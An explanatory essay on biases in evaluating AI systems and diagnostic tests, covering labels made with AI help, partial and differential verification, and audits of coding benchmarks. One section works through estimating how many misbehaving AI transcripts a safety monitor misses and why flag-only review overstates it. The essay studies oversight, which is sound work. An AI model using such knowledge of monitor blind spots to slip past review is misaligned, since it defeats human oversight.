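Labelling data by hand is slow, so developers often have a model suggest labels for people to check. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers the labels that an LLM judge proposes. To discourage rubber-stamping, it makes reviewers pick a label from a list rather than click "approve". The reviewers' labels then become the reference set for deciding which automated judges are good enough to use. A candidate judge has an advantage if it, or a closely related model, suggested the labels that reviewers saw.

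Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the size of this advantage in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and marked the themes that came up. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw a model's suggestions. The investigators then graded the model against each group's labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

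| Model graded | F1, labels from unaided people | F1, labels from people shown its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The model's labels are the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the workers' labels. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it, since the workers who saw suggestions didn't finish faster and did about as well on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

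The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those with GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. Agreement among the workers, which researchers often take as a sign of reliable labels, rose too. All five unaided workers chose the same label as GPT-4 for 8% of its suggestions, compared with 38% when the suggestions were highlighted on the screen.

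The task was subjective and had no independent right answers, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. Crowdworkers may also defer to the AI more than experts would. But the gain of 0.32 for GPT-4 is much larger than the usual differences between competing models.

Taking the suggestions from a model other than the one being evaluated would probably only partly reduce the bias. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unaided workers, so labels that shift towards one model's answers are likely to be biased towards the other's too.

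Benchmark makers can at least check whether using a model to help make labels favours that model's family. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check. For one of its four sources of problems, GPT and Claude models proposed which passages to mark, and experts refined every proposal. If this had favoured those families, their models should have done unusually well on that source. But the four GPT and Claude models tested scored on average 70% as high on that source as on the others, and so did four models from other families. This suggests that the labels didn't favour the GPT and Claude families, but the comparison would miss an advantage shared by all language models.

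A similar problem can arise after labelling. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a person and an AI system both graded handwritten university exams. After a review, the researchers revised eleven of the human grades and seven of the AI's, and used the revised grades in all their statistics. The average gap of 0.85 marks out of 20 therefore measures agreement after the review. If the reviewers saw both grades, this gap can't show how closely the two would agree when grading separately.

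### Translations edited from machine output

Translation companies often have people correct a machine's output, which is called post-editing and costs less than translating from scratch. The corrected text can then serve as the reference for grading other systems. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) examined 24,220 post-edited translations from English to Hindi at Amazon. Turning a system's output into the post-edited version would take an average of 0.43 edits per word for the old system, whose output people had corrected, and 0.52 for a newer model. The post-edited version was closer to the old system's output in 55% of cases and to the newer model's in 24%.

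Some of that closeness might have existed anyway, because a translator working from scratch could also have preferred the old system's vocabulary. Dhaipule and colleagues had no translations made from scratch for comparison.

They then trained the newer model in several ways and graded the results twice. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with the reference, in this case the post-edits. The other measure is the share of segments that pass seven quality checks by an LLM judge, which didn't use the post-edits:

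| Version of the newer model | BLEU | Change in share passing all checks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.4 | – |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | 45.8 | +1.8 points |
| Trained with the StalePO method | 36.4 | +14.9 points |

The version with by far the largest gain in quality has the lowest BLEU score. Professional translators confirmed the gain on 2,000 segments, finding an improvement of 13.8 points. The same reversal occurs in the worked example, where a better system loses because the labels resemble another system's output.

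Post-editing isn't the only cause. Amazon's style guide calls for everyday words, including some borrowed from English, while the post-edits often use formal Hindi. The StalePO version would also have lost points against references written from scratch in that formal style. BLEU sometimes gets the order right. The method with the second-largest gain in quality, 7.4 points, scored 41.0, well above the untrained model.

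### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

A conscientious grader might see the AI's answer and then research the question independently. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They were studying scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker judge, such as a person, can reliably check a more capable AI system.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, discussed the question with a chatbot, and then answered again. The chatbot was right on three of each person's four questions when asked directly, but participants knew only that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

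In a study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them less inclined to adopt its answer. They also did better than the other participants on questions the model got wrong, though this result comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

The second experiment gave people a better chance to find mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they rated their confidence in each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and rated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

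The freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half the freelancers had a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, and in the first wave, people who had it did slightly worse.

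Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, in which people who expect an answer to be right give too much weight to anything that supports it. For example, someone who confirms three minor claims in GPT-4's explanation may come to trust its conclusion even though the fourth claim is wrong. That's plausible, but the online evidence may also have been misleading. The questions were hard, and someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer could have searched for 20 minutes and settled on the same wrong option. The research was still of some use, since confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong than when it was right.

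Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this small group at random, but there is no sign that seeing the answer made people more accurate.

### When the same model ranks and grades

A label can repeat a system's answer even when no person is involved. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with search engines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. Evaluators traditionally pay people to judge whether each document is relevant to a query, but a language model can do it faster. Developers can also use a language model inside the search engine to rank documents by relevance. If the evaluators and developers use the same model, the search engine ranks documents by the same judgements later used to grade it.

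Dietz and colleagues used an LLM evaluator called Umbrela to compare 60 systems from a 2024 search competition. On the original systems, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better for only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's relevance grades and evaluated them again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human judgements.

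The re-sorting also improved the search results by the human judgements, so it's reasonable for a developer to re-sort with such a model. The error is to grade the result with the same model. The demonstration is an extreme case because it re-sorted with the same grades that later became the answer key. A developer who ran Umbrela independently might get slightly different grades, and one who used a related model might get a smaller boost.

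### Are graders learning from the answer or deferring to it?

A defender of assisted labelling can reply that people make mistakes too, and that seeing the AI's answer may help a grader produce a better label. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, overlooked some clear cases that a language model caught. One was an Italian complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests the writer is vegetarian. If graders change their minds because the AI has pointed out something real, the AI's higher score is deserved.

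A higher score against the assisted labels can't settle the matter, because learning and deference both produce it. To separate them, investigators need each grader's judgement from before and after seeing the answer, and a reference standard from experts who never saw it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had both. Participants judged medical images, saw an AI model's output and could then change their decision. The investigators scored the changes against the dataset's original labels and against an independent standard set by radiologists:

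| Reference standard | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 184 | 59 | +4.9 points |
| Independent standard | 61 | 40 | +1.5 points |

Seeing the AI's output helped a little when measured against the independent standard, but less than a third as much as when measured against the original labels. The two rows don't cover the same cases, since the second includes only 27 unambiguous images. A model trained on the original labels would also tend to repeat their errors, so people who followed it would seem to improve when scored against those labels.

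Even the 61 and 40 don't prove that people learned anything. When there are only two possible answers, someone who always defers to the AI will be right whenever it is right. If the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, blind deference produces about 60 improvements for every 40 mistakes. The investigators therefore have to compare how often people switch when they start out wrong and see a right answer with how often they switch when they start out right and see a wrong one. Blind deference makes the two rates equal, while learning makes the first higher.

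A good AI may give few wrong answers, so investigators may have to plant some. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a figure "according to the AI", but the investigators had chosen the figures and knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People can also be too suspicious. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anybody who didn't know a technical distinction.

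Graders who see an AI's answer may therefore remove its obvious slips but leave its more serious misunderstandings in the labels. However, some participants would probably have made the same mistakes unaided, and the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Better evidence of deference is that people with a favourable attitude towards AI missed more of the errors, even after the investigators allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

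Dietz and colleagues recommend planting errors in routine labelling too, and rewarding annotators who find them. The method also works when the grader is a language model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that showed judges a randomly chosen score and presented it as an earlier judge's. Because the score was random, it carried no information about the answer.

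Evaluators can get some of the benefit of the AI's answer without showing it to annotators at the start. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In a blinded review of disagreements between the human labels and *TalkTag* (2026), a system that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, reviewers accepted the system's version in 25 of 44 cases. Its score on sentences containing errors rose from 66.7% to 82.8%. Because the review was blinded, deference to the AI is unlikely to explain the rise. But the reviewers looked only at disagreements, so the score could not have gone down.

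Even if graders learn from the AI and label more accurately, their labels can still overstate its accuracy, because their remaining errors are more likely to match the AI's. Assisted labels may well be good enough for training another system, but evaluators grading the model that made the suggestions need at least a sample of labels from people who haven't seen its answers.

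## Outputs checked selectively or by different standards

Hiding an AI's answer from the graders doesn't help if the answer determines which cases they grade. This problem is called partial verification, and it affects the company whose staff read only the conversations a monitor flags.

Selective checking is common in medical research, because few doctors would order a biopsy for a patient who seems healthy and has a negative test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several counts of the resulting bias. One review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary heart disease.

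### Checking what a monitor flags

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts of an AI system at work and flags 300. Reviewers check all 300 and find that 60 are bad, meaning that the system really did misbehave. They also pick 97 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts at random, and one of those is bad:

| | Bad | Fine | Checked | All transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 240 | 300 | 300 |
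| Not flagged | 1 | 96 | 97 | 9,700 |
| Total | 61 | 336 | 397 | 10,000 |

An evaluator who uses only the 397 checked transcripts gets a sensitivity of 60 out of 61, or 98%, and a specificity of 96 out of 336, or 29%. Both figures are badly wrong because the reviewers checked only one in a hundred of the unflagged transcripts. The one bad transcript they found in that sample stands for about 100 bad transcripts, and the 96 fine ones stand for about 9,600. The corrected sensitivity is 60 out of 160, or 37.5%, and the corrected specificity is 9,600 out of 9,840, or 98%.

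The monitor misses most of the bad transcripts and rarely flags a good one, but the naive figures make it appear to catch nearly all the bad ones and constantly raise false alarms. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the same reversal in a hypothetical study of a cancer scan, where correction lowers the sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

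The positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is 20% with or without the correction because it depends only on flagged transcripts, and the reviewers checked all of those. If a company publishes only its monitor's precision, the figure is therefore accurate, but it would be the same whether the monitor missed 10 bad transcripts or 10,000.

Some evaluators treat every unchecked case as negative. In the monitor example, this would raise the suspiciously low specificity to 98%, which is about right, but leave the sensitivity at an inflated 98%.

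Clinical machine learning often labels untested patients as free of disease, according to Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Many definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory tests, for example, so an untested patient doesn't count as having sepsis. The labels are less accurate for groups that doctors test less often. If doctors order fewer heart examinations for women than for men at the same risk, the records will miss more of the women's heart disease. A model trained on those records may then underestimate women's risk, and doctors who follow it will test women even less. But Chang and colleagues show that a model will perform equally well for two groups, however unequally doctors test them, if the groups have the same characteristics and the same relationship between those characteristics and disease.

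### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Write *T* = 1 if the monitor flags a transcript, *D* = 1 if the transcript is bad, and *V* = 1 if somebody checks it. Sensitivity is the probability of a flag given a bad transcript. Bayes' theorem expresses it through the reverse probabilities, of a bad transcript given a flag or no flag:

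P(*T*=1 | *D*=1) = P(*T*=1) P(*D*=1 | *T*=1) / [P(*T*=1) P(*D*=1 | *T*=1) + P(*T*=0) P(*D*=1 | *T*=0)]

The evaluator knows how often the monitor flags a transcript, because there is a verdict for all 10,000. The shares of bad transcripts are known only among the checked ones, and the correction uses those shares for the unchecked ones too:

0.03 × 0.2 / (0.03 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 1/97) = 0.006 / 0.016 = 0.375

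This step is valid if, among transcripts with the same flag status, the checked ones are bad as often as the unchecked ones:

P(*D*=1 | *T*, *V*=1) = P(*D*=1 | *T*)

The decision to check a transcript may depend on what the evaluator has recorded, here the flag, but not on anything else correlated with the transcript being bad. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts satisfies it by design.

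This correction doesn't work when suspicion prompts the checks. Suppose the 9,700 unflagged transcripts contain 100 bad ones, as before, but reviewers read only the 100 transcripts that drew a user complaint, and find 20 bad ones. If the evaluator applies that 20% rate to all 9,700, the monitor would appear to have missed 1,940 bad transcripts, giving a sensitivity of 3%. Without the correction, the monitor appears to have caught 60 of 80 bad transcripts, a sensitivity of 75%. The true sensitivity is 37.5%, so the correction replaces a large overestimate with a large underestimate.

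The remedy is to record the complaints and sample the rest separately. If the reviewers also check a random sample of 120 from the 9,600 unflagged transcripts without a complaint and find one bad, it represents 80 bad transcripts among the 9,600. Adding the 20 from the complaints gives the correct total of 100 missed transcripts.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, extended the method to three tests at once, which a company with several monitors would also need. In their study, 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate cancer. The investigators advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. The correction sorts the men into eight groups by combination of results and estimates the cancer rate within each group.

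Of the men without a biopsy, 220 had negative results on all three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had spotted a lesion on his MRI scan. The correction therefore applies the result of one man, singled out by that software, to 220 others. Day and colleagues advise giving the reference standard to a random share of people with negative results. They prefer another method, multiple imputation, which uses a statistical model to fill in the missing diagnoses many times. It can use more information about each patient, but it also needs the data to be missing at random.

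### How much depends on one bad transcript

Random sampling removes the bias in the monitor example, but the corrected sensitivity still depends on a single transcript. It would have been 100% if the reviewers had happened to find no bad transcripts among the 97, and 23% if they had found two.

An exact 95% confidence interval for a rate of 1 in 97 runs from 0.03% to 5.6%. The monitor may therefore have missed between about 3 and 544 bad transcripts. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 96% down to 10%, so a company with these data can't tell whether its monitor is excellent or nearly useless.

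This is the problem that Cronin and Vickers warned about. In their example, doctors scan 500 patients, biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five. Each of these five has a large effect on the corrected sensitivity:

| Cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
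| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study 2,000 times to see how much chance could change its result. Each simulated study had 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and used a test with a true AUROC of about 0.75. When 10% of patients got the reference standard, the corrected AUROCs averaged 0.758, so the correction was right on average. But they varied so much between studies that they were no more precise than results from an ordinary study with 100 patients.

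They then changed which patients got the reference standard:

| Share verified | Which patients | Middle 95% of AUROCs | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly those with high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | Spread fairly evenly over all scores | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the bottom 30% of scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |
| 60% | More with high scores, but many with low ones | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |

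Checking 10% of patients across the whole range of scores gave more reliable results than checking 60% but leaving out those with low scores. Evaluators with a fixed number of reviewer hours should therefore spend more of them on outputs that a monitor passed. If the reviewers in the monitor example read a fifth of the unflagged transcripts (1,940) and found 20 bad ones, the estimate would still be 37.5%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 28% to 50%. That is a lot of reading for a modest gain in precision, and rarer misbehaviour would require even more.

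Reviewers would find bad transcripts faster if the evaluator sampled more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold. This is legitimate if the evaluator records the sampling rates and weights the results accordingly. But if reviewers check only a few of the lowest-scoring transcripts, each bad one they find there will count for hundreds in the weighted results.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published work. In a study of a swab test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, 122 of 435 participants got the reference standard, and the reported corrected sensitivity was 100%. The investigators had found no false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The correction was much more stable in a heart scan study with 14,273 patients and 32 false negatives. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 false negatives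 or 62% with 40.

### Comparing two monitors

Evaluators can tell which of two monitors is more sensitive without knowing how many bad transcripts both miss. They run both monitors on the same transcripts and check everything that either one flags. Each monitor's sensitivity is the number of bad transcripts it caught divided by the same unknown total, so the total cancels out in the ratio of the two sensitivities. If one monitor catches 60 bad transcripts and the other catches 45, the second is three quarters as sensitive as the first, whether there were 70 bad transcripts or 700.

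Studies of AI in breast cancer screening often make this kind of comparison. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations. Reading with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as the programmes' ordinary reading (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). They name verification bias as the main limitation, because only seven of the studies looked up women with negative screens in a cancer registry, and the other six counted only cancers found at screening. This contradicts their statement that eleven of the studies included cancers that appeared between screenings. A ratio near 1 helps in deciding whether to replace one way of reading with the other, but both could be missing a third of all cancers.

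Most of these studies were simulations on past examinations, which complicates the comparison. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, there may be no record that it was right, because nobody did a biopsy at the time. In one of the American studies, the software dismissed the 19% of examinations with the lowest scores, and the radiologist's original decision stood for the rest. This procedure kept 172 of the 173 cancers that the radiologists had found, which suggests that the software would lose few, but the design couldn't show whether it would have found cancers that they missed.

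A randomised trial avoids the difficulty. In the Swedish MASAI trial, reading with AI support found 244 cancers in 39,996 women and standard reading found 203 in 40,024, so the detection rate was 1.20 times as high with AI support. Nobody checked the women with negative screens, but the rates can still be compared directly because random allocation makes the true number of cancers about the same in both groups. These numbers don't give either group's sensitivity.

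### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call partial verification the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a label. It can make a model look worse as well as better. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) gives the example of software that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when it can confidently predict the result. If the doctors follow the advice, the easy cases never get a result, so the hospital can check the software only on the hard ones.

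To measure the effect, researchers trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict abnormal results for three blood tests, then simulated what would happen if doctors followed every alert. The AUROC measured only on the tests doctors would still order was up to 20% lower than the true AUROC. A hospital could therefore remove software that still worked, believing it had deteriorated.

A company could make the same mistake with a monitor if it automatically blocked outputs with very high scores, released those with very low scores, and sent only the doubtful ones to human reviewers. The reviewers would then label only the cases that are hardest for the monitor to classify.

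Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts, such as 5%. The doctors order those tests as usual, and the evaluator counts each result 20 times (1/0.05). In the simulations, this method, called inverse probability weighting, recovered the true AUROC. The correction in the monitor example works the same way. Each of the 97 checked transcripts had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected, so each counts as 100.

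The advantage of withholding alerts at random is that the evaluator sets the probability and therefore knows it. An evaluator could instead rely on the tests that doctors order despite an alert, but doctors probably ignore alerts for particular patients, for reasons that may not be in the record. Withholding alerts in this case leads to some unnecessary blood tests. Withholding an alert about a dangerous output would be a bad idea, but reviewers can instead read a random sample of blocked and released outputs with the alert still on.

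Without random checks, a model's performance on labelled cases can be misleading. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition by cardiac catheterization, threading a thin tube to the heart to look at its arteries, but they do this only for patients who worry them.

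Some forms of the syndrome do not show up on an ECG. Suppose, hypothetically, that one patient in ten has such a hidden form, whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors test nearly everybody with an alarming ECG, so about a tenth of those tested have it. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 have the hidden form. Doctors test 90 of these 100 because they have worrying symptoms, but only 90 of the other 900, so half of the tested patients with a normal ECG have the hidden form. A model trained on tested patients will therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of the hidden form, even though only ten of the 820 untested patients with a normal ECG (1.2%) have it.

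Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in data from the emergency department of an academic hospital. They first trained three models on patients who had a catheterization there, to predict which of them would get a stent or bypass surgery. They also took models trained at a hospital in Chongqing, China, on patients who had all had their arteries examined, each for a different diagnosis. For the untested patients in the emergency department, they used a substitute outcome, a major cardiac event within 30 days:

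| What the model learned to predict | AUROC, tested patients (stent or bypass) | AUROC, untested patients (cardiac event) |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass, three models | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that chose a model by its AUROC among tested patients would have picked one from the first row, and all of those ranked untested patients worse than chance. The model for blocked arteries, which usually show on an ECG, performed only moderately among tested patients but was the best of these among the untested. Unstable angina often doesn't show on an ECG, and the model trained on it ranked untested patients in reverse order of risk. Of the tenth it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored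 highest.

The two columns measure different things, and a patient can have a cardiac event for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. Doctors may also have decided some patients were too frail for catheterization, and frail patients have more cardiac events. That could explain part of the reversal. But the models in the first row also did worse than chance at ranking patients by risk of death, and the blocked-artery model did well on the same untested patients, so the choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation.

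In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to prevent the reversal by reweighting the tested patients. This worked when the weights reflected the true chance of being tested, including the influence of symptoms missing from the model's input, but not when they were based only on the ECG. The Begg and Greenes correction likewise requires the evaluator to know everything that influences both the checking and the outcome. A company that investigates ordinary-looking transcripts only after a tip-off could therefore train a monitor to treat such transcripts as suspicious, and no reweighting by their content would fix it.

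### Different checks for different outputs

In differential verification, the index test's result determines which check a case gets. The elbow study, for example, relied on a telephone call for adults who could straighten the arm. Pavlou and colleagues give another example, a large study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram. For the other 74, the investigators relied on follow-up and counted the scan as right if no sign of a clot appeared. Follow-up could miss a small clot that dissolved by itself.

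Kane found both forms of verification bias in two of the three studies of police drug evaluations. The investigators ran laboratory tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation. In one study, they tested blood for methaqualone (a sedative) or mescaline (a hallucinogen) only if an officer had predicted that drug, so the tests could not show when an officer had overlooked either one.

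The effect on an AI evaluation depends on how the checks differ. Suppose a monitor looks for security holes in 1,000 programs, 100 of which have one. It flags 60 of those 100 and 40 of the 900 sound programs, so its true sensitivity is 60%. A security expert correctly judges every flagged program. The unflagged programs only go through automated tests, which find 20 of the 40 remaining holes. The records then list 80 programs with holes, 60 of which the monitor flagged, so its apparent sensitivity is 75%.

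Suppose that the automated tests also give false alarms for 43 of the 860 sound programs that the monitor passed. The records then show 123 programs with holes, and the monitor's apparent sensitivity drops to 49%. A weak check on unflagged cases can make a monitor look too good if the check misses faults, or too bad if it gives false alarms. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, likewise concludes that differential verification can bias results in either direction.

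Having the expert examine all 1,000 programs would remove the problem. If that's too expensive, the expert can examine a random sample of the unflagged ones, and the evaluator can apply the Begg and Greenes correction to the expert's results alone. The evaluator can then use the automated tests to decide which programs to sample more heavily, but not to label any of them.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

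An evaluator who suspects that some labels are wrong will naturally look first at the cases where the AI disagrees with the labels. In medicine this is called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. Investigators compare a new test with an imperfect older one, send only the disagreements to a third test, and correct the older test's results wherever the third test contradicts them.

A benchmark with a faulty answer key shows what goes wrong. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. A model's answers compare with the key as follows:

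| | Key is right | Key is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches the key | 760 | 30 | 790 |
| Model differs from the key | 190 | 20 | 210 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model answers the 20 tasks in the lower middle cell correctly but is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. It is marked right on the 30 tasks in the cell above because it makes the same mistakes as the key. The published score is therefore 79% (760 + 30 out of 1,000), while the model's true score is 78% (760 + 20).

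Suppose the benchmark's makers now re-check the 210 disagreements without error. They find the 20 tasks where the model was right and correct the key, which raises the score to 81%. If they had re-checked all 1,000 tasks, they would also have found the 30 mistakes that the model and the key share, and the score would have been 78%. Re-checking only the disagreements therefore moved the score from one point too high to three points too high.

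In general, let *s* be the number of shared mistakes and *r* the number of right answers that the key marks wrong. The published score is too high by *s* − *r* answers. Re-checking only the disagreements restores credit for the *r* right answers but leaves credit for the *s* mistakes, so the repaired score is too high whenever there are shared mistakes. It is still closer to the truth than the published score if *r* is more than twice *s*. For example, if a model gives the true answer on 45 of the 50 faulty tasks and shares the mistake on the other five, the repair moves its score from 4 percentage points too low to half a percentage point too high.

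Comparisons with other models are distorted more. After the repair, the 30 wrong answers left in the key are exactly the ones that the first model also gives. A second model might get the same 760 tasks right and also give the true answer on all 50 tasks with faulty keys. Its true score is 81%, but it scores 78% with the repaired key, which marks 30 of its correct answers wrong. The first model's true score is 78%, but it scores 81% with the repaired key, so the benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order.

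The FDA, which regulates medical tests in America, tells manufacturers not to estimate a test's accuracy from results revised in this way. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from only the cases where the first two tests disagree, even if the third test is a true reference standard. Investigators must also apply that standard to at least some of the cases where the first two tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for when no gold standard exists, reaches the same conclusion and calls the estimates biased.

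Some investigators follow this advice. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) describes a new test for respiratory infections that disagreed with an established one on 86 results. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and with the established one in 31. Reclassifying the results to match the third test would have made the new test look better, but the investigators changed none of them because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed.

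For a benchmark, checking a sample of the tasks where the model matches the key would be enough. If the makers check 79 of these 790 tasks, they should find about three where the shared answer is wrong, which suggests about 30 in all. That brings the estimated score back to 78%. Because three is again a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 72.5% to 80.4%, but it still shows that 81% is too high.

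### Audits that start from failures

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests rather than an ordinary answer key, but these tests can be faulty in the same two directions. Tests that are too strict reject correct solutions, and tests that are too weak accept wrong ones. Which fault an audit finds depends on which solutions are checked, because overly strict tests show up among rejected solutions and weak tests among accepted ones.

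OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults, mostly tests that required a particular implementation (35.5%) or behaviour that the task description never mentioned (18.8%). Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

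The 2024 audit of SWE-agent had instead examined patches that passed. It found leaked fixes and weak tests, the two faults that give a model undeserved credit. Neither audit could have found what the other did, and using only one of them to correct the scores would have moved the scores in only one direction.

OpenAI also found something close to a shared mistake. Its later model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a Django release. An audit of the tasks that GPT-5.2 failed would have skipped this one. Auditing the tasks that a different model failed, as OpenAI did with o3, reduces this problem to the extent that the two models fail on different tasks.

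In SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, OpenAI thoroughly reviewed only the tasks that automated software had flagged as possibly broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), the software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks after reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents supervised by a researcher classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five per task, classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

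Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, following the convention of treating unchecked cases as negative. This makes the filter's sensitivity 100% by assumption. If the engineers would have judged one in ten of the unflagged tasks broken, their figure would be 40% instead of 34%. The share of broken tasks among those unflagged may be lower than that, since the filter could have been deliberately oversensitive, but reviewing a few dozen of them would have given an estimate.

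Dan and colleagues went through the whole benchmark for SWE-Bench Pro V2, and their records suggest how much an audit can miss if it relies on flags. They used two automated audits. In one, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its reports. This flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the model's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the other audit had not flagged. Those 39 tasks support using model failures as one of several ways to find faulty tasks, because some faults appear only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

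Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents had called broken. Engineers then examined every flag, and a final review covered all 731 tasks. Of the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged, 323 were still repaired. Most repairs in the final review were to grading files and may not have changed any model's result, but 116 were edits to instructions, usually to add a requirement that the tests already enforced. In all, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%.

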